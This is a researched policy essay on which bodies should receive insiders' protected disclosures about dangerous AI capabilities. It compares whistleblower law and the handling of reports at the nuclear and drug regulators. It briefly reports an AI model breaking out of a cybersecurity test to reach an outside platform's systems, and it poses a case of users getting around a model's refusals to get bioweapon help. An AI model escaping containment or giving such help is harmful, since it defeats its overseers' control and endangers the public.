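# Which institution should receive protected disclosures about dangerous AI capabilities

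## What is a protected disclosure, and why does it matter who receives it?

A protected disclosure, commonly called whistleblowing, is a report of wrongdoing or danger that an employer may not legally punish a worker for making. Punishment includes dismissal, demotion, lost pay, a bad reference, or the threat of any of these. A worker who is punished can usually seek money or their old job back by suing the employer or complaining to a government agency. The protection depends on what the worker reports, how well founded the worker's belief is, and which person or body (the recipient) the worker tells.

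In AI, the people with something to report are insiders: employees, former employees, contractors and outside evaluators with non-public knowledge of a developer's work. An insider may learn that a model has a dangerous capability, meaning it can do something that could contribute to grave harm, such as help make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or escape its developer's control. This is most likely to happen at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models (statutes usually define the term by computing power and sometimes by revenue). Some laws also require the company itself to report dangers and accidents to the authorities. Managers control these incident reports, so the reports are least useful when managers think an insider is wrong or would rather keep the problem quiet.

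Possible recipients include AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models but usually have no power to regulate them; regulators with powers over AI; sectoral regulators, which supervise one industry or field of law, such as securities or medicines; state attorneys general; legislators; and independent organisations outside government. Some of these can understand a technical evaluation but have no power to issue orders, while others have extensive powers but would need someone to explain the evaluation to them.

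### Protection in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

The United States has no general federal law that protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has legislated by industry and subject, often after a scandal. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) covers subjects from age discrimination and antitrust to asbestos in schools. The statutes differ in the recipients they allow. An employee who reports money laundering may go to the Treasury, the Attorney General, any federal regulator or law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or a supervisor. An employee of a school authority who finds asbestos in a building is protected for telling the public. A few federal laws also pay informants a share of the penalties their information helps to collect.

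A worker whose subject is not covered by any of these statutes must rely on state law, which for employees of frontier developers mostly means California law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California's general statute protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to a government agency or inside the company. Illinois and New York also protect reports of danger to public health or safety. Judges in many states have ruled that an employer may not fire someone for a reason that violates clear "public policy", but workers can rarely know in advance whether a court will apply that rule to their case.

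British law ties protection to the recipient much more explicitly. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which covers England, Scotland and Wales, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of a short list of failures. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations, and past, present or likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. What else the worker must show depends on who receives the disclosure. A worker who tells the employer does not have to show anything more. Outside the company, the normal recipient is a prescribed person, a body or office that the government has listed by order for stated subjects. The worker must then reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within the subjects listed for that recipient. Disclosure to a newspaper or on social media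 must meet more conditions: the worker must not act for personal gain, must act reasonably in all the circumstances, and must have a further ground, such as an earlier report, a well-founded fear of reprisal or a failure of an "exceptionally serious nature".

The list therefore has a large effect on which disclosures are protected, and ministers can change it. The latest order took effect on 2 June 2026, according to the update history of the government's *Whistleblowing: list of prescribed people and bodies*. When the Security Industry Authority (SIA), which regulates private security firms, gained prescribed status in 2026, it explained that workers who reported to it now had greater legal protection. Only the SIA's legal status as a recipient had changed, since the body and the facts a worker might bring to it were the same as before.

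The EU has done most to regulate what happens after a report arrives. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, requires every member state to name authorities to receive reports, and lets insiders report to them without telling the company first. The authority must acknowledge the report within seven days, follow it up diligently, and tell the insider within three months (six in justified cases) what it has done or plans to do. If the matter is outside its remit, it must pass the report securely to an authority that can deal with it. It must also prevent unauthorised staff from accessing the reporting channel and train the people who run it.

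Britain imposes lighter duties on recipients. The government's guidance *Whistleblowing: for prescribed persons* (2026) advises these bodies to take concerns seriously. Their firm obligation, with some exemptions, is to publish each year how many disclosures they received, how many they decided to act on, and a summary of the action they took.

The EU protects reports on a narrower range of subjects than the other of the two. The report must concern a "breach", meaning an act or omission that breaks EU rules in certain fields or defeats their purpose. Breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, came under this protection only on 2 August 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* records. Before then, insiders could already use the anonymous inbox of the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. National laws also vary in quality.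 A 2024 Commission report, summarised by artificialintelligenceact.eu, found that several member states still needed to improve the range of subjects they covered and their measures against retaliation.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Public argument about AI whistleblowers began with a contract that OpenAI gave departing employees. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned (quoted in Willison, 2024). Shares make up much of the pay at frontier AI developers. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity portion at 44 to 57 per cent for engineers at Anthropic, based on self-reported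 data. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by declining to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

OpenAI retreated within a week. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the reply of its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its documents. On 23 May, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported, the company released most former staff from the clauses, said it would remove the clauses from future exit papers, and apologised. The law that had allowed the agreements did not change. LawAI points out that American courts generally let adults sign away their rights. A judge may refuse to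 enforce a gag against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees will want to test this in court. British law makes any such term void so far as it would stop a protected disclosure, and the EU Directive frees people who report under it from liability for breaking confidentiality.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By TIME's count, eleven came from OpenAI, and six of the thirteen withheld their names. *A Right to Warn* argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help the signatories because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they worried about were "not yet regulated". They asked AI companies to give up agreements that ban risk-related criticism, to support a culture of open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns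 with the board, with regulators and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They accepted that insiders should try an adequate anonymous process first once one existed, but wanted insiders to remain free to tell the public until then.

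So the letter's compromise depended on a recipient that did not yet exist. Even if a company honoured every one of these requests, its employees could still have nobody outside the company who understood the evidence and could act on it.

In July 2024 it emerged that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, about the company's non-disclosure agreements (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). The SEC has rules against contracts that discourage people from reporting to it, but no rule about what an AI model may be able to do. The complainants brought it the part of their grievance that fell within its powers.

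### Why AI fits these laws badly

The signatories complained that the risks were not yet illegal, and this is still true of many of them. A company could train a model with a dangerous capability, discover it in its own tests and release the model anyway without clearly breaking any statute. Sayidali and colleagues therefore argue that Congress should protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger, a standard that already applies to federal employees. When they wrote in August 2026, bills to do this for AI workers were pending in Congress. California's SB 53 already gives some insiders part of this protection.

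Whistleblowing has a strong record against fraud. According to figures cited by Ganz and Koch, whistleblowers uncover 40 per cent of it and internal audits 16.5 per cent. Those figures may not carry over to dangerous AI capabilities. Fraud is already a crime, and it leaves accounts that an outside investigator can read. The evidence for a dangerous capability is usually a set of test results, whose meaning depends on how the testers phrased their questions, what they compared the answers with and how far a real user could get past the model's refusals. Most of this evidence is secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly because publishing it could help people who would misuse it. The exit agreements were easy to understand and safe to print, and a week of press coverage was enough to end them. Press coverage of a model's skill with pathogens could itself do harm, so a confidential recipient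 is much more valuable here than in the dispute over exit agreements.

Timing is the remaining difficulty. Developers set release dates and work towards them. In a letter to OpenAI, Grassley (2024), an American senator, cited press reports that the company's safety team had rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet the company's own launch date. Harm may come within days of a release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back help the model has already given, and nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded. Danger can also arise before release, as when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues, who give this example, doubt that the law would clearly have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government.

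### Two questions: is the insider safe, and does anything happen?

Most writing on AI whistleblowers is about retaliation, which is what the statutes regulate and what insiders fear. But protecting the person who reports a danger does not by itself address the danger. American law assigns protecting the person and acting on the report to different offices. For example, someone who reports money laundering sends the information to the Treasury or the Attorney General. If their employer then fires them, they complain to the Secretary of Labor, whose department could get them their job back without stopping the laundering.

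The reverse also happens. Kokotajlo had little legal protection, and OpenAI changed its contracts all the same.

A report averts harm only if four things happen. An insider makes it; the recipient understands it; the matter lies within the recipient's authority; and the recipient acts in time. Suppose that each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. These figures are invented, and only the arithmetic matters. The chance that the report works is

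0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

Now suppose that the recipient has almost no authority over the matter, so that the third figure drops to 0.1:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 ≈ 0.05.

Better protection for insiders would barely help here. If the law protected insiders so well that everyone with something to report came forward, the first figure would rise to 1, but the result would rise only to about 0.06. Raising the recipient's authority from 0.1 to a moderate 0.6 would lift the result to about 0.31 with no change in protection. The weakest step limits the result because the product can never exceed its smallest factor.

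The steps also affect one another. Ganz and Koch argue that potential whistleblowers stay silent mainly because they believe nobody will act. They offer no figures, and their work is partly advocacy (Koch runs a non-profit that supports AI insiders), but the reasoning is plausible, because few people will risk a career and a large block of shares for a report they expect to be ignored. If a weak recipient halves the number who come forward, the 0.05 above falls below 0.03.

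### Seven tests for a recipient

Ganz and Koch ask that agencies receiving AI disclosures have technical expertise, offer confidential and anonymous channels, work to deadlines and publish results. They add that having an agency with the power to act matters as much as the protections do. The idea of a secure and independent channel comes from the EU Directive. These points and the four steps lead to seven questions to ask about any recipient.

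1. Legal reach: does the law protect an insider who takes this danger to this recipient, even if nobody has broken a law? Where the answer is no or unclear, a careful lawyer will advise the insider to keep quiet.
2. Technical competence: can the recipient's own staff, or experts whom it can call on at once, judge tests of an advanced model? Somebody has to tell a real danger from a tester's mistake while the developer argues that it is a mistake.
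3. Secure receipt: can the recipient take in the report without exposing the insider, the developer's secrets or the hazardous material? A leak could spread the capability that the insider was trying to contain.
4. Power to act: may the recipient demand documents, examine the model, and delay or stop its release? Without such powers it can only persuade, or pass the report to someone who has them.
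5. Speed: can it get from first contact to a decision within days? A correct finding that arrives after the release may come too late to prevent the harm.
6. Independence: is the recipient free from the developer's influence, and from any political or commercial stake in the release? The EU Directive itself provides for cases in which an authority is "in collusion with the perpetrator".
7. Duty to answer: must the recipient acknowledge the report, tell the insider what it did, and publish figures such as its substantiation rate, the share of investigated reports that it found wholly or partly true? Insiders need some reason to think that a report is worth the risk, and outsiders need a way to tell a working channel from a dead one.

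### The test case

It helps to test every candidate institution against the same invented case, because abstract tests are easy to pass on paper. A safety tester at a frontier developer finds that a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon once a user gets around its refusals. The tester reports this internally. Managers read the results, decide that the company's filters will block such requests, and overrule the tester. Release is ten days away. The tester has the test records and the managers' written decision, and no law has clearly been broken.

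British law protects the tester fairly well in principle, because a disclosure about a likely danger to health or safety qualifies even if no law has been broken. In practice, the tester must find a prescribed person whose listed subjects include the danger. In the EU, the tester would need reasonable grounds to believe that the managers' decision breached the AI Act or defeated its purpose. An authority could acknowledge the report on day seven, give its first substantive answer almost three months after the release, and still meet every deadline in the Directive. The Directive protects people who go straight to the public when they reasonably believe that a breach threatens irreversible damage, but going public would also reveal what the model can do.

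In the United States, the answer depends on the state. LawAI discusses a nearly identical example and concludes that California's general statute would not cover it but that SB 53 probably would, because its definition of catastrophic risk, according to Gantt, includes expert-level help with biological weapons. Even under SB 53, the company might argue that the tester was only doing their job, since safety testers are paid to find dangers. Ganz and Koch warn that some employers treat warnings about dangers as ordinary work that whistleblower law does not protect.

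The tester may also be wrong. The filters may be as good as the managers think, or the model's advice may look expert but fail in a laboratory. The recipient has ten days to find out, and it needs enough skill and independence to tell the tester that the managers are right, if they are.

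## How does the nuclear regulator handle reports from insiders?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power stations and many other users of radioactive material in the United States. An engineer whose managers have overruled a safety warning can take it to the NRC, which employs engineers who can judge the evidence and can fine the company or refuse it a licence. Employees of AI developers mostly have no comparable regulator to turn to.

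The NRC calls such a report an allegation. Its staff follow a manual, *Management of Allegations* (2024), also known as Management Directive 8.8.

### From the first call to the closing letter

An allegation is any unverified claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity that the NRC regulates. The insider does not have to point to a broken rule. NRC staff do not count problems that employees mention to them in the course of official business, or problems that the company has already logged for correction, unless someone complains that the company is handling them badly. The NRC would consider a claim from an engineer in the position of the overruled AI tester.

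Any NRC employee may receive an allegation, and every new employee learns the procedure, normally within 30 days of starting. Employees may not accept information off the record. If a caller will not give contact details, the employee explains that the NRC can see the phone number and asks whether it may call back if public safety requires it. The employee then sends the report to an allegation coordinator, who follows the case until it closes.

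The coordinator convenes a review board of at least three people, chaired by a senior manager. Lawyers and investigators join when the allegation involves retaliation or a deliberate breach of the rules. The board judges how serious the danger would be, decides who will look into the allegation and by when, and records its reasons. If the danger may be immediate, managers can act first and convene the board afterwards.

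The board's main choice is whether to send inspectors or ask the company to investigate itself. NRC policy is to ask the company "whenever possible and appropriate", because the company already has the people, equipment and documents. The board normally avoids this if the request would expose the insider, if the company could use it to obstruct an investigation, or if the allegation concerns the managers who would receive it. A company that investigates must describe how qualified and independent its reviewers were. NRC staff must then check at least part of the answer, for example by looking up a document the company cited or doing their own inspection. In an emergency these exceptions do not apply, and staff will normally contact the company at once.

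The NRC can also use its resident inspectors, who work full time at a power station. NRC managers tell them about open allegations at their site, but not who made them unless the inspectors need the name to investigate. A resident inspector can check a suspect pump or logbook during normal rounds, which helps conceal the allegation. The inspection report does not mention it, and staff need a senior official's approval before telling the company that an allegation prompted the inspection. If a recipient of disclosures has nobody on site, any visit it makes may suggest to the company that somebody has complained.

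The manual sets these normal time limits:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Employee sends the report to a coordinator | 5 days from receipt |
| Review board first meets | 30 days from receipt |
| Insider receives a letter acknowledging the report | 30 days from receipt |
| Insider receives an update on an open case | every 180 days |
| Board looks again at an open case | after 6 months, then about every 4 months |
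| Insider who disputes the result receives a reply | 30 days from the objection |

NRC offices need only work through the case as a whole "as promptly as resources allow". *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a campaigning group, gives the NRC's goal as 180 days. An AI tester with ten days until release could not rely on this timetable and would have to persuade the NRC to treat the report as an emergency.

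Staff must decide whether each concern is valid before closing a case, unless the board concludes that there is too little information to tell. The NRC then sends the insider a letter with the facts, its evaluation and its conclusion on each concern. It may confirm that the insider had the facts right but explain why they do not amount to a safety problem. In security cases, the NRC withholds details that an attacker could use, and if the concern might apply to many sites, it also withholds its conclusion. If the insider objects, the board must meet again.

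A separate rule covers allegations that arrive while the NRC is deciding whether to grant a licence or approve an operation. Staff must assess how serious each unresolved concern is and recommend whether to delay the decision. Where possible, they must finish this assessment at least 30 working days before the company expects to be ready. The rule has force because the company cannot go ahead without the NRC's approval. American federal law does not require frontier developers to get such approval before releasing a model, so the recipient of a report about a model would need some other power to stop its release.

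### How far the NRC can protect a name

Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) share an insider's name only with colleagues who need it, and will neither confirm nor deny to the company that a particular person made a report. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the inspectors who investigate don't know who the source is, but the NRC manual allows managers to give them the name if the investigation requires it.

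The NRC also tells insiders that it may have to reveal their identities to deal with an immediate danger, obey a court, inform Congress or another agency, support a hearing or pursue a deliberate violation. Freedom of information law can occasionally force it to do so as well. Someone who would otherwise refuse to talk can ask for a written confidentiality agreement, though these agreements also have exceptions.

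In a small workplace, the facts of an allegation may be enough to identify the person who made it. For this reason, the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 leaves out site-by-site figures for most users of nuclear material other than power stations and fuel plants. A team testing an AI model for one hazard may be even smaller, which would make its members easier to identify.

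### Section 211: who deals with retaliation

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 forbids employers to punish nuclear workers for raising safety concerns. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain in writing to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluates the underlying safety concern and may separately investigate and penalise the employer for retaliation, but it cannot order reinstatement or payment of lost wages.

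The Labor Department and the NRC can work at the same time. If a worker takes a job dispute only to the Labor Department and it notifies the NRC, NRC staff obtain a copy of the complaint and open a case on the safety concern, which brings the danger to engineers' attention.

Before investigating retaliation, the NRC checks whether the worker's account supports a reasonable suspicion that it occurred. The account must suggest that the worker raised a safety concern and then suffered some harm at work, and that the people responsible knew about the concern and acted at least partly because of it. If it does, the NRC offers mediation. If the two sides settle and NRC lawyers find no unlawful gag clause in the agreement, the NRC closes the case without an investigation or penalty. The worker may get money or a job back quickly, but the employer avoids a public finding that could have warned other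 managers.

Few workers win a finding of retaliation from the NRC. According to the NRC, 41 per cent of the 2024 complaints of retaliation at reactors passed the first test. By the end of April 2025 it had upheld none of the 2024 complaints, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of those that had passed the first test and closed, 83 per cent ended because the worker withdrew. The NRC's one preventive tool is to warn a company's senior managers in advance that it is watching, which it can do if a worker has good reason to fear retaliation and agrees to be named.

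### What the yearly figures show

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, 3 per cent fewer than the 268 it received in 2023. The number began to fall in 2015 and to rise again in 2021, and it is now at about its 2018 level. Part of this change came from the construction of two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, where workers made 38 allegations in 2021 and only four in 2024, when construction was over.

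Not all of these reports came from whistleblowers. The main sources were employees, contractors, members of the public, anonymous informants, the NRC's own staff and the companies themselves. Companies reported 48 per cent of the concerns about deliberate or reckless violations. These company reports are more like the incident reports that AI laws require from developers than like protected disclosures.

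In 2024 the NRC substantiated 18 per cent of claims about reactors and 39 per cent of claims about other users of nuclear material. Both rates were below their five-year averages (22 and 47 per cent) and their 2023 peaks (26 and 56 per cent), though some of the 2024 cases about other users were still open. The gap may reflect the kind of claim more than the honesty of the people reporting. Many reports about other users concern radioactive products for sale online, which an official can check far more easily than a suspicion about a reactor. The NRC's annual report gives no figures for how long cases take.

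A substantiated report does not always lead to action, but data for individual sites show how often one does. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists 20 allegations that plant workers and outsiders made about the River Bend plant in Louisiana between January 2022 and June 2026. A companion NRC table counts 11 of those as substantiated and followed by regulatory action, such as a formal violation or an order. For Quad Cities, in Illinois, it counts one of 19. These proportions are rough because a single action may cover several allegations about the same problem, but they show that insiders at some sites were usually right, which the national average conceals.

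### Millstone: a warning about a practice the NRC had tolerated

The program's best-known failure was at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at its owner, Northeast Utilities, found that workers refuelling the oldest reactor routinely moved its entire core into the storage pool for used fuel. The plant's safety analysis assumed that they would normally move only about a third. Galatis feared that the pool's cooling system could not cope with the extra heat if something else went wrong. Managers resisted for years. When Galatis went to the NRC, its staff had already known about the practice for about a decade and had not stopped it.

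In August 1995 Galatis and a local group petitioned the NRC to act against the company. In March 1996 TIME magazine put Galatis on its cover. By then the NRC was investigating much wider problems at Millstone, and all three reactors were soon out of service. The NRC required a vote of its commissioners before any of them could restart. In 1997 it proposed a fine of $2.1 million, a record at the time. One reactor returned to service in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never restarted.

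The NRC had technical competence and ample power, but it had tolerated the practice Galatis reported, so agreeing with him meant admitting that its own staff had been wrong. An AI authority that had reviewed a model without objecting would be in the same position when an insider reported a danger in it.

In October 1996 the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to hire an independent organisation to oversee how it treated employees who raised concerns. Restarting Millstone then depended partly on whether workers felt able to speak. That May, the NRC had also published two policy statements, one on nuclear workers' freedom to raise concerns and one on protecting the identity of people who report to it. Millstone was not the only cause of these changes, because an NRC team had already reviewed whistleblower protection in January 1994. Today, under the NRC manual, complaints about the agency's own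 staff go to its Inspector General, a separate internal watchdog. This helps with misconduct, but it may help less when honest officials have accepted a practice for so long that they no longer see it as a problem.

### Watts Bar and Saint Lucie: acting on fear itself

The NRC now treats fear of speaking up as a safety problem in its own right. It calls a workplace "chilled" if a whole team or department believes that managers discourage them from raising concerns. In March 2016 it concluded that reactor operators at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee did not feel free to raise concerns, and it sent a letter requiring the plant's owner, the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, to explain how it would fix this. In November 2020 the NRC proposed a fine of about $900,000 for violations related to a 2015 reactor start-up at Watts Bar, including giving the NRC inaccurate information.

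The NRC's account of Saint Lucie, a plant in Florida, shows how it detects a chilled workplace. Each year it compares the number of allegations from workers at each site with the national median, which was three in 2024. It looks more closely at a plant with two reactors if the number is more than three times the median, which in 2024 meant more than nine. Saint Lucie had 20 that year, up from four in 2023, and Quad Cities had 11.

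At Saint Lucie, an inspection team first interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and found that they felt free to raise concerns. A specialist in workplace safety culture then led interviews with about 75 people in operations, the department that runs the reactors. That team concluded that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own managers, because of how senior managers had behaved. The NRC could easily have missed this if it had stopped after the first 12 interviews. At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke to 179 people and found the environment adequate, so a surge in reports does not prove that workers are reluctant to raise concerns with their managers.

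Inspectors returned to Saint Lucie in December 2024 and March 2025, and on the second visit found no new problems. The NRC did not send the company a formal chilling effect letter, and it could not issue a notice of violation for the chilled environment alone, because no regulation requires a company to maintain a healthy one. Although the NRC had established that managers discouraged a whole department from speaking, it closed all six of that year's retaliation complaints from the site without upholding any. A third of the people who had complained chose not to pursue the matter.

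Reports about Saint Lucie then fell to three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. Operators may have regained confidence in their managers, or they may have given up on the NRC. The March 2025 interviews support the first explanation.

### Is the NRC too close to the industry?

The NRC gets most of its budget from fees paid by the companies it licenses, and its staff deal with those companies every day. Critics argue that such a regulator will side with a company over an employee when the facts are unclear. Their most concrete complaint is that the NRC often hands allegations back to the company.

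In 2007 a former security manager told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that guards were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC passed the matter to the plant's operator, which reported that it could not confirm the claim. Months later a television station obtained film of guards asleep. A panel of senior NRC executives then reviewed how the case had been handled, and the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2010) lists the panel's recommendations among the documents that informed that edition.

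In 2009 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to the NRC's policy of referring "as many allegations as possible" to companies and wanted it to refer as few as possible. The NRC now keeps responsibility for the case when it questions a company, and must verify part of the answer, but it still normally asks the company. The practical argument for doing so is that the NRC cannot send inspectors to check every claim, and a company that learns of a real fault can repair it the same day. At Peach Bottom, however, the operator was judging its own security force, and the NRC did not learn the truth until someone produced a film.

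Some evidence also counts against the critics. At Saint Lucie the NRC believed operators over their senior managers, and at River Bend more than half of the allegations led to regulatory action. Low substantiation rates do not show who is right, because a timid regulator and a careful one could both reject four reports out of five. Millstone and Peach Bottom suggest a narrower criticism, that the NRC is least reliable when it has tolerated the reported practice or leaves the company to find the facts. An AI authority that depended on developers to run its tests could have both faults.

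### Staffing and independence in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules and license reactors faster (Executive Order 14300). The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, reported that Ho Nieh, who now chairs the commission, has defended its autonomy while arguing that rising demand for electricity obliges regulators to act faster.

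The NRC also had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. The NRC expected to use the equivalent of about 2,280 full-time staff in the 2026 fiscal year. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the losses included many senior executives and subject experts, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). An NRC list of staff on leave before resigning included six senior resident inspectors in Region II, which covers the south-east. That region includes Saint Lucie and Watts Bar, and it produced 79 per cent of all concerns about chilled workplaces in 2024.

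A reorganisation of the NRC has changed who runs its allegation program. ANS's *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing* (2026), from the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, links the reorganisation to Executive Order 14300. Previously, the Office of Enforcement oversaw the program and appointed the adviser who checks every two years how well other offices handle allegations. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026) explains that it is no longer a separate office. Its allegations staff move to the office for nuclear materials and to a new organisation under a Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector, which also takes over supervision of the program. The NRC planned to put its investigators under the same chief and expected this to bring closer cooperation. But the head of inspection will now oversee how the NRC handles insiders'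 reports, which may imply that inspectors missed something.

The NRC may reduce both safety and security inspections under plans described in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026). In September 2026 two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked Nieh to list every inspection that the NRC had deferred or narrowed to make room for its new work. In their letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), they counted 47 regulations under revision. Fewer inspections would make insiders a more important source of information, but would also leave the NRC with fewer people to check what insiders report.

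The NRC took 71 of its more serious enforcement actions in 2025, down slightly from 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Many of the 2025 actions will have begun before the departures and the reorganisation. Insiders are also still coming forward at at least one plant. At Palisades, a Michigan plant that its owner has been bringing back from permanent closure, the NRC received eight allegations in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, compared with three in all of 2024.

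## How do drug-safety authorities handle reports from insiders?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States and inspects the factories that make them. Like the NRC, it employs experts who can check an insider's claim and has strong powers to act on it. Unlike the NRC, it receives reports through several separate offices and does not publish a count of insider reports about medicines.

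### Routes into the FDA

An insider at a drug company can write to the ombuds at the FDA's medicines centre, which reviews new drugs and monitors those already on sale. The ombuds is an official who hears complaints from outside, and industry whistleblowers, often anonymous, have used the office to report manufacturing violations and counterfeit drugs. The FDA says the ombuds may shield a confidential source from public disclosure but will break confidentiality if there is an evident and imminent risk of serious harm. Confidentiality is therefore least certain for people who report the most serious and immediate dangers.

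Insiders can report crimes to the FDA's Office of Criminal Investigations. A 2012 copy of its online form, *Report Suspected Criminal Activity*, let informants stay anonymous but warned that this might limit what investigators could do. The office has more than 200 special agents, and the FDA credits them with over 166 arrests and 142 convictions in the 2024 fiscal year. The office does not publish how many of those cases began with an insider or how many tips produced no results.

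The FDA's best-known reporting system, MedWatch, collects reports of suspected side effects, not accusations of wrongdoing. Patients and doctors submit reports, and drug companies must report any side effects they learn of. The FDA receives about two million such reports a year. The system can reveal a danger only after someone has been hurt. A whistleblower, such as a chemist who knows that a colleague fabricated purity tests, would have to go elsewhere.

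### Which workers the law protects

No federal statute specifically protects drug-company employees who warn the FDA about a dangerous medicine. Food workers have had such a law since 2011. If an infant-formula company fires someone for reporting a breach of food law, that person can complain to the Department of Labor, much as a nuclear worker can.

Drug-company staff rely instead on laws written for other purposes. The False Claims Act protects people who try to stop fraud against the government. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Employees of federal contractors and grant recipients may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, but only if the danger relates to the contract or grant. State laws fill some of the gaps.

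These laws give more protection to a scientist who finds forged data than to one who reads genuine data and concludes that a medicine is too dangerous to sell. The second scientist is in much the same position as the AI tester in the test case, whose managers have hidden nothing but disagree with the tester. American employment law also rarely applies to workplaces abroad, where companies make many of the medicines that Americans take.

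The EU gives drug-company staff clearer protection. Its Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU rules on the safety of medicines, and people who report these breaches to an EU agency get the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

### The False Claims Act and the Justice Department

The False Claims Act gives American insiders a second recipient for their reports. It penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money and lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. Public health programs buy large quantities of medicine, and a company that sells them substandard drugs may be making false claims.

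The insider files the lawsuit in secret and gives the Justice Department the evidence. A judge keeps the case sealed for at least 60 days, and often for years, while the department investigates. It may then take over the case or leave the insider to pursue it alone. The company can owe three times what the government lost, plus penalties. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, a successful informant typically receives between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. (Financial regulators run award programs on a similar principle.)

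Insiders filed 1,297 of these lawsuits in the 2025 fiscal year, up from the previous record of 980 in 2024. The Justice Department reported more than $5.3 billion in settlements and judgments in 2025 from insiders' lawsuits, including ones filed in earlier years. Health care accounted for $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion recovered in all cases under the Act, but that includes money from insurers and hospitals as well as drug companies. These figures don't show how often a lawsuit took a dangerous product off the market.

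A False Claims Act case requires that someone deceived the government and that money is at stake, so a danger alone does not support one. A frontier developer that lied about its safety tests to win a federal contract might face such a lawsuit, but the managers in the test case have not lied to anyone.

### Ranbaxy: eight years from first email to guilty plea

Dinesh Thakur managed research information at Ranbaxy, an Indian generic drug maker. In August 2004, Thakur's manager, Rajinder Kumar, asked for a review of the company's test data. The reviewers found invented or misused data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. Kumar reported this to board members, got no response and resigned. Thakur left in April 2005.

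*Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), a Fortune magazine investigation, reconstructed what happened next from company documents, FDA records and interviews. On 15 August 2005 Thakur wrote to regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil and to the World Health Organization, using a false name and deliberately broken English. None of them replied. The disguise protected Thakur but made the message easy to ignore. Thakur then wrote directly to the head of the FDA, and an official arranged a conference call.

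Ten days after the call, the FDA announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy AIDS medicine for children. The official, Edwin Rivera-Martinez, told Thakur that the approval predated Thakur's first contact and that only proof of fraud could reverse it. The FDA had taken the report seriously, and within two months Rivera-Martinez's division had requested urgent inspections. But the FDA followed its normal practice for foreign factories and gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice. In January 2006 Thakur warned that executives had moved into two plants to produce the missing paperwork.

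FDA inspectors gave the Paonta Sahib plant a clean report in December 2004, when they had no inside information. In February 2006, inspectors knew from inside information where to look, and they found that staff routinely discarded raw data and kept drug samples without records.

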